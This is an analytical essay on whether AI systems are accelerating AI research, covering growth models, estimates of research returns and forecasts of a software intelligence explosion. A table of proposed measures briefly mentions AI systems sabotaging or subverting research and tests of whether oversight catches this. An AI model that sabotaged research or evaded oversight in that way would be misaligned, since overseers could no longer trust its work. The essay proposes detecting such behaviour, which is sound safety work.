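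### The pace of progress

If AI labour were greatly speeding up research, AI systems should by now be improving faster than before. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace that it could attribute to AI. A smaller speed-up, such as 1.5 times, would be consistent with that finding.

Progress on one public measure, the time horizon of the best models, does seem to have sped up. Anthropic says that it now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven in the past. The dates make it hard to credit AI labour for this. By Anthropic's figures, Claude models went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that, which is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown,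 but progress was at least as fast before coding agents were in wide use as afterwards.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a wider range of abilities, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that it rose more slowly before April 2024. AI wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code until 2025, so AI labour probably did not cause that speed-up. AI has since come to write a large majority of that code, but the best score's rate of increase has not clearly changed.

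A moderate effect would be hard to see, however. Suppose that better algorithms account for half of the index's rise of 14 points a year, and that AI labour has made algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast. The index would then rise by about 18 points a year. After six months it would be only about two points above the old trend, and Cunningham and colleagues report a difference of one point between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The index gives good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold speed-up, but very little against one of 20% or 50%.

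### Why the pace has changed so little

The simplest explanation is delay. If an agent finds a better training method in May, it has no effect on capabilities until the company has trained, tested and released a model that uses it. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, so most of the benefits may not have reached a released model by October. If the index is still rising at about 14 points a year at the end of 2027, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

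Another explanation is that research needs more than labour. The table applies the earlier formula for research effort, with a weight of one third for labour, to the productivity gains workers report. It assumes that experiment compute stays the same and that the gains are real.

| Output per researcher | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.12 times | 1.11 times |
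| 2 times | 1.26 times | 1.22 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

So even if every researcher did produce four times as much, research effort would rise by at most 60%, and the company's pace would not have to double. The companies have also added a lot of compute, which should have raised effort further, but they were adding compute quickly before 2025 too. This limit on the gain from labour seems the strongest of the explanations, because it requires no unusual assumptions and would apply even without any delay.

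The gains may also have come mainly in work that isn't the main limit on research progress. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued this in his 2025 post *State of play of AI progress*, against forecasts that AI would make research 100 times as fast. He says such a speed-up would require research to be limited entirely by compute efficiency and the difficulty of implementing ideas. He thinks much of it involves looking through data, building intuitions and making risky training runs on a hunch. For example, his team found that adding a small dataset about following instructions also improved its model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, not something researchers could have reached by steadily raising a score.

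The agents' limited role in planning at OpenAI and the weaknesses of research agents on open-ended questions both fit Lambert's account. But an agent that runs ten times as many experiments should also make more lucky finds, provided somebody notices them. Lambert also doubted that companies would give much of their scarce compute to AI researchers, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for coding inference suggests that they have started to.

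Human review may also be slowing AI research. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that people were producing more code but writing fewer review comments per line. Accounts that run fleets of automated agents received far fewer comments per line. Some researchers have almost stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

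If people review less, review no longer slows the work much, but more mistakes may get through. A hidden bug in an experiment can waste more time than careful reading would have taken, especially if other experiments build on the false result. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at debugging, and weren't significantly faster on average. AI systems can take over some of the checking. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service, it found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of them.

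Alternatively, AI labour may have made a large difference, and progress would have slowed without it. If improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, a company needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace. The NanoGPT contest gives mixed evidence. Early on, a 1% improvement cost about $200 of work, mostly because contestants were copying techniques that already existed elsewhere. Once they had to invent their own, the cost rose to about $2,500. It then stayed roughly the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR finds this stability surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

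This last explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI labour. Testing it would be easier if the companies published better figures on what goes into their research.

### Better measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to collect. Several are more about people's ability to oversee AI systems than about the pace of research.

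| Source of evidence | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tests; comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; the use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work under different levels of review; incidents in which AI systems subvert research |
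| Company records | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute is divided among uses; compute's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without human approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures in combination, because each has weaknesses. A smaller research staff, for instance, might mean that AI has replaced people, or just that the company has cut its budget. Companies may also publish good results and withhold poor ones, so the paper suggests they could report some figures to governments in confidence.

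The record of how researchers spend their time could be especially useful for judging the pace of research. If AI saves a researcher ten hours a week on coding but the researcher spends eight of them checking AI-generated code, productivity surveys could easily miss the time spent checking. The paper proposes collecting this record with automatic time-tracking software, though staff may well object. Comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams would also fill the main gap in METR's NanoGPT study, but they are expensive because they require skilled participants.

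None of the 14 measures directly tests whether staff understand the research they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, without letting them consult an AI system. If nobody on the team could explain the work, it would stop until somebody could. These audits might slow research in the short run, but they would show whether the companies are moving faster than their staff can follow.

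Measures of this kind still wouldn't separate the contribution of labour from that of compute. To do that, Cunningham and colleagues would like a company to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. As an easier substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. But doubling is too small a change for this to work, because the gains from doubling labour differed by only six percentage points between the two imaginary laboratories, and no manager can guess that precisely.

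Cunningham and colleagues also suggest running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour. This looks more promising because a company can't easily hire ten times as many researchers for a single project, but it can run ten times as many agents. With experiment compute fixed, ten times the labour would raise research effort 2.2-fold in the first laboratory and 1.4-fold in the second, a difference large enough for a company to notice.

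## Whether a speed-up would grow or fade

An experiment with ten times as many agents would show how much AI labour speeds up research at first. Whether the speed-up then grows or fades depends on two opposing effects. Better algorithms let the same chips supply more AI labour, which makes research faster. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

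A Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrates this with a toy model. A data centre can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

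If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Even an endless series of them would take only eight months in total. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

### The law of motion

The earlier equation for the pace of progress, which economists call a law of motion, expresses the same contest:

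dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where β records how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency, A, rises, and λ is the duplication penalty on research effort, R. The growth rate of efficiency is therefore

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises too.

Efficiency grows steadily only when λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The returns to research are therefore

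r = g_A / g_R = λ / β.

If effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles twice a year, r is 2. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

If AI systems do the research, and we assume for now that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, then R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as algorithms improve if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

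The table uses a λ of 0.6 and starts from a large speed-up, with the first doubling taking 30 days instead of about six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| 3rd | 43 | 30 | 25 |
| 5th | 61 | 30 | 20 |
| 10th | 149 | 30 | 13 |
| All ten together | 760 | 300 | 202 |

With r at 0.7, the speed-up is almost gone after ten doublings, and the eleventh takes about six months again. But by then efficiency has risen about a thousandfold in two years, compared with about 18-fold at the old pace. With r at 1.3, all future doublings together take about 330 days, so efficiency in the equation reaches infinity within that time. Some physical limit would stop it before then.

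In one of Forethought's scenarios, each doubling took 35% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of 0.7 with no duplication penalty. In another, each doubling took 37% less time than the last, which corresponds to an r of 3, also with no penalty. The penalty makes both the fading and the acceleration more gradual.

### Estimates from past research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research behind them grew. Karthik Tadepalli collects the main results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They include estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

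| Estimate | Method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency gains in several fields, divided by growth in research inputs | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, adjusted for fixed chips and other differences | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, with published papers as the input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
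| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition, with published papers as the input | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running models, divided by growth in company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges also include values below it. The value of r also seems to vary between kinds of software. Forethought reports that Epoch AI's central estimates were 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimisation problems and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logical puzzle.

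The research input is hard to measure. A count of papers about language models leaves out ideas that came from image recognition, and a count of company staff leaves out academics whose results the companies use. Tadepalli gets his estimate of 1.07 by dividing by the growth of staff at the frontier companies, which was about 2.4-fold a year. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would raise the estimate to about 4.4. The right figure depends on how much the leading companies rely on research done elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

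### When the stock of chips is fixed

Most of these estimates come from periods when experiment compute was growing along with the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that takes account of both inputs, using figures for OpenAI. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Expressed as continuous growth rates, these are 1.3 and 0.85. With compute making up two thirds of research spending, research effort grew at

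0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15.

Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, a growth rate of about 1.1. The returns to research were therefore 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. A small error in either figure could mean the true value is above 1.

But this return assumes that labour and experiment compute grow together. If the stock of chips is fixed and labour has a weight of one third, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a log scale. The estimate of 0.96 then falls by two thirds, to 0.32. The same cut lowers the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63. Even if efficiency rose tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed, the company estimate would be only about 0.67 after the cut.

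AI labour alone could sustain an acceleration only if r were above 3. If labour replaces experiments less easily than this calculation assumes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, no value of r would be high enough, because research effort would approach a limit while improvements kept getting harder to find.

Davidson and Houlden still get an r above 1 for a fixed stock of chips. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in stages.

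| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI workers more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The cut from 4 to 3 is small for such a serious obstacle. Their model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so if the number of useful experiments used to grow as fast as the number of researchers, holding that number constant should halve r. The final figure would then be about 0.8, and the speed-up would fade. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies haven't been able to run more experiments of that size over time. If that were true of all useful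 experiments, the estimate would need no cut and the final figure would be about 1.6. The size of this adjustment can therefore determine whether progress accelerates, and the evidence for it is weak.

### Whether experiments become cheaper too

The cut by two thirds assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Forethought replies that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. If a new training method halves the compute needed for each experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so both inputs to research grow.

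How much this helps depends on how much cheaper the experiments become. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run 2^k times as many useful experiments. With labour's weight at one third, research effort then grows as A^(1/3 + 2k/3), and progress accelerates if

r × (1/3 + 2k/3) > 1.

| Extra experiments from each doubling of efficiency | k | r needed for acceleration |
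|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| 41% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If k is 1, labour and experiments grow at the same rate, so it doesn't matter how easily one replaces the other. The two estimates of r based on papers, 1.26 and 1.89, would then be high enough for the speed-up to grow, while the company estimate of 0.96 would be slightly too low. If k is 0.5, substitution still matters. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the slower-growing input eventually determines the rate of progress, and r has to be above 2 instead of 1.5.

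The NanoGPT speedrun supports the reply. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the same chips can run more than twenty times as many full trials in the same time. But the contest has a fixed target. An AI company wants methods that improve its best model, and it will normally use better algorithms to make that model more capable rather than to shrink its training run. If a convincing test has to be a hundredth of the size of the largest training run, it needs as much compute after the improvement as before, and k is 0.

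A company could get around this by holding the capability of its models constant for a while and training them with less and less compute. It could then run many more AI researchers and experiments, though the researchers would be no smarter. But methods discovered in ever smaller training runs might fail in large ones.

The history of published innovations also suggests a k below 1. Barnett found that the compute used for each one grew about 2.5-fold a year while algorithms were improving, although researchers may have used more only because they had more. Experiments that need less compute therefore weaken the objection about a fixed supply of chips, probably by a lot for work on small models and by much less for methods that need testing near full scale.

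### Tadepalli's two conditions

The calculations so far treat AI labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli instead tracks capability, α, the share of research tasks AI can do, separately from efficiency, ν, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both improve with A, which in his model stands for the general level of AI technology:

ν = c × A^η and 1 − α = A^(−μ).

A 1% rise in A therefore raises the output of each chip by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. With chips and human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

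λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The first condition is again that r be greater than 1, applied to the supply of AI labour. The second is that the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves quickly, those human tasks eventually limit progress. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, the company spreads the same AI labour over more and more tasks. In the long run, the smaller of the two ratios determines whether progress accelerates.

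Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86). The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. He gives half the weight to the highest, which measures how quickly models have come to need less inference compute for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The highest estimate alone would give a ratio of 1.36, and the lowest alone would give 0.1. The lowest counts only the gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, which are arguably the most relevant gains for a company that can't train larger models.

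Tadepalli estimates that the capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1. He calculates it from the growth of METR's time horizon, attributing 46% of that growth to better algorithms. The calculation also depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks, and his main estimate of that division uses only the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower the ratio to about 1.4.

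To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew values for the six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates without judging how likely each value is. Much of the data also comes from before AI systems did a significant share of research, and some of the growth rates he compares cover different years.

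The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Acceleration occurs in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of growth rates and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth. A figure near 50% mostly reflects uncertainty about this rate.

Another reason not to use the 49% as a forecast is that Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so none of its 200,000 draws accounts for the objection about fixed chips. If he had counted experiments among the inputs that drove past progress, the efficiency ratio would have been about 0.8 instead of 1.07.

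### How strong the feedback is now

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would eventually lead. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (rise in research effort from more capable AI) × (rise in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They set r at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points has to raise research effort by 1%, so a gain of one point has to raise it by about 15%.

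No one has directly measured how much each point adds to productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to only about 0.6% more research effort, so the acceleration would fade.

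The true figure may be lower, since the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Even if the gain is real, it raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, when labour has a weight of one third.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If AI had been no help for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of the last eight would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

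The threshold depends on r. It would be about 19% per point if r were 0.83, as in computer chess, but only about 8% if r were 1.89, the paper-based estimate for language models. The reported gain would meet the lower threshold. So the calibration is reasonable evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by 2026, especially as the pace of progress hadn't clearly risen. It is much weaker evidence about systems that score another 20 points higher.

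The calculation also leaves out a second source of feedback. Better algorithms make models cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies, which may find further ways to make them cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the total feedback above the threshold even if the main feedback alone were below it. They think this second source is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test mostly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

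Even a feedback loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. At first, their work makes training much more efficient. But even if that process eventually needed no compute, the other would still use as much as before, so training as a whole would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect AI progress to have some.

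### A forecast for fully automated research

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the law of motion to forecast what would happen after AI systems took over all of AI research. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, including gains from more compute.

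The forecast covers a company that has just increased its research labour 900-fold. It assumes that the company's stock of chips then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand the results. The simulations draw four quantities at random.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
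| Returns to research, r, with fixed chips | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Elasticity of the pace of progress to extra parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 tenfold gains | 11 | 16 |

The last row is the most speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first suitable AI system would take about 10^28 operations to train, while a person's lifetime of learning is equivalent to roughly 10^24. AI training would therefore need about four tenfold gains in efficiency to match human learning. They then guess how much better than human learning an ideal method could be, for example with better-chosen material or without the physical constraints of a brain. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

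With the middle values, progress accelerates only slightly. The second doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the first. After roughly a 70-fold gain in efficiency, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. Progress would still be very fast for a while, because it began at eight times the old pace.

Most of the one-year forecast seems to come from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone require six years of software progress. To achieve that in one year, an initial speed-up that held steady would have to be at least sixfold, which has a 60% chance under their distribution. Ten years of overall progress would require at least a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. The full simulations give 57% and 18%, so the runs in which progress accelerates and those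 in which it fades appear to roughly cancel out over a year.

The most extreme outcomes depend more on the speed-up growing over time. The simulations give a 12% chance of ten years of progress within four months. That would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before, well above the largest initial speed-up the simulations allow.

The initial speed-up is therefore the first part of the forecast to question. Davidson and Houlden base it partly on the guesses of the five researchers whom Forethought interviewed. They also assume that labour can keep replacing experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower, the initial speed-up would be smaller and would fade sooner. Earlier AI systems may also have found many of the easy improvements by the time research is fully automated. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which automation arrives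 gradually and report that it supports the same broad conclusion.

Other forecasters have been more cautious, but they answered a different question. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. These estimates allow for the possibility that AI research is not automated by then, so they don't directly contradict the 60%.

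### Far outside the data

A more basic problem is that the data come from conditions very unlike those in the forecast. Economists developed the law of motion for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Staff at frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, which is already unusual, but the forecast starts with a 900-fold increase in labour. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that g_A / g_R measures the returns to research only while efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, and they don't expect it to stay steady if the feedback becomes strong.

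The equation gives implausible answers for very large increases in labour. With λ at 0.6 and no limit from chips, a millionfold increase in labour would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Algorithmic efficiency would then double about once an hour, though many single experiments take longer than that. This happens because the equation has no term for the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

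Progress could also be faster than the equation implies. Davidson and Houlden leave out the possibility that AI systems better than any human researcher would discover an entirely new way of building AI. In Tadepalli's model, an AI system with far better research taste than any person counts only as a cheaper way to do a task that AI could already do. Nobody has data on what such a system would add, because no human researcher has had that ability.
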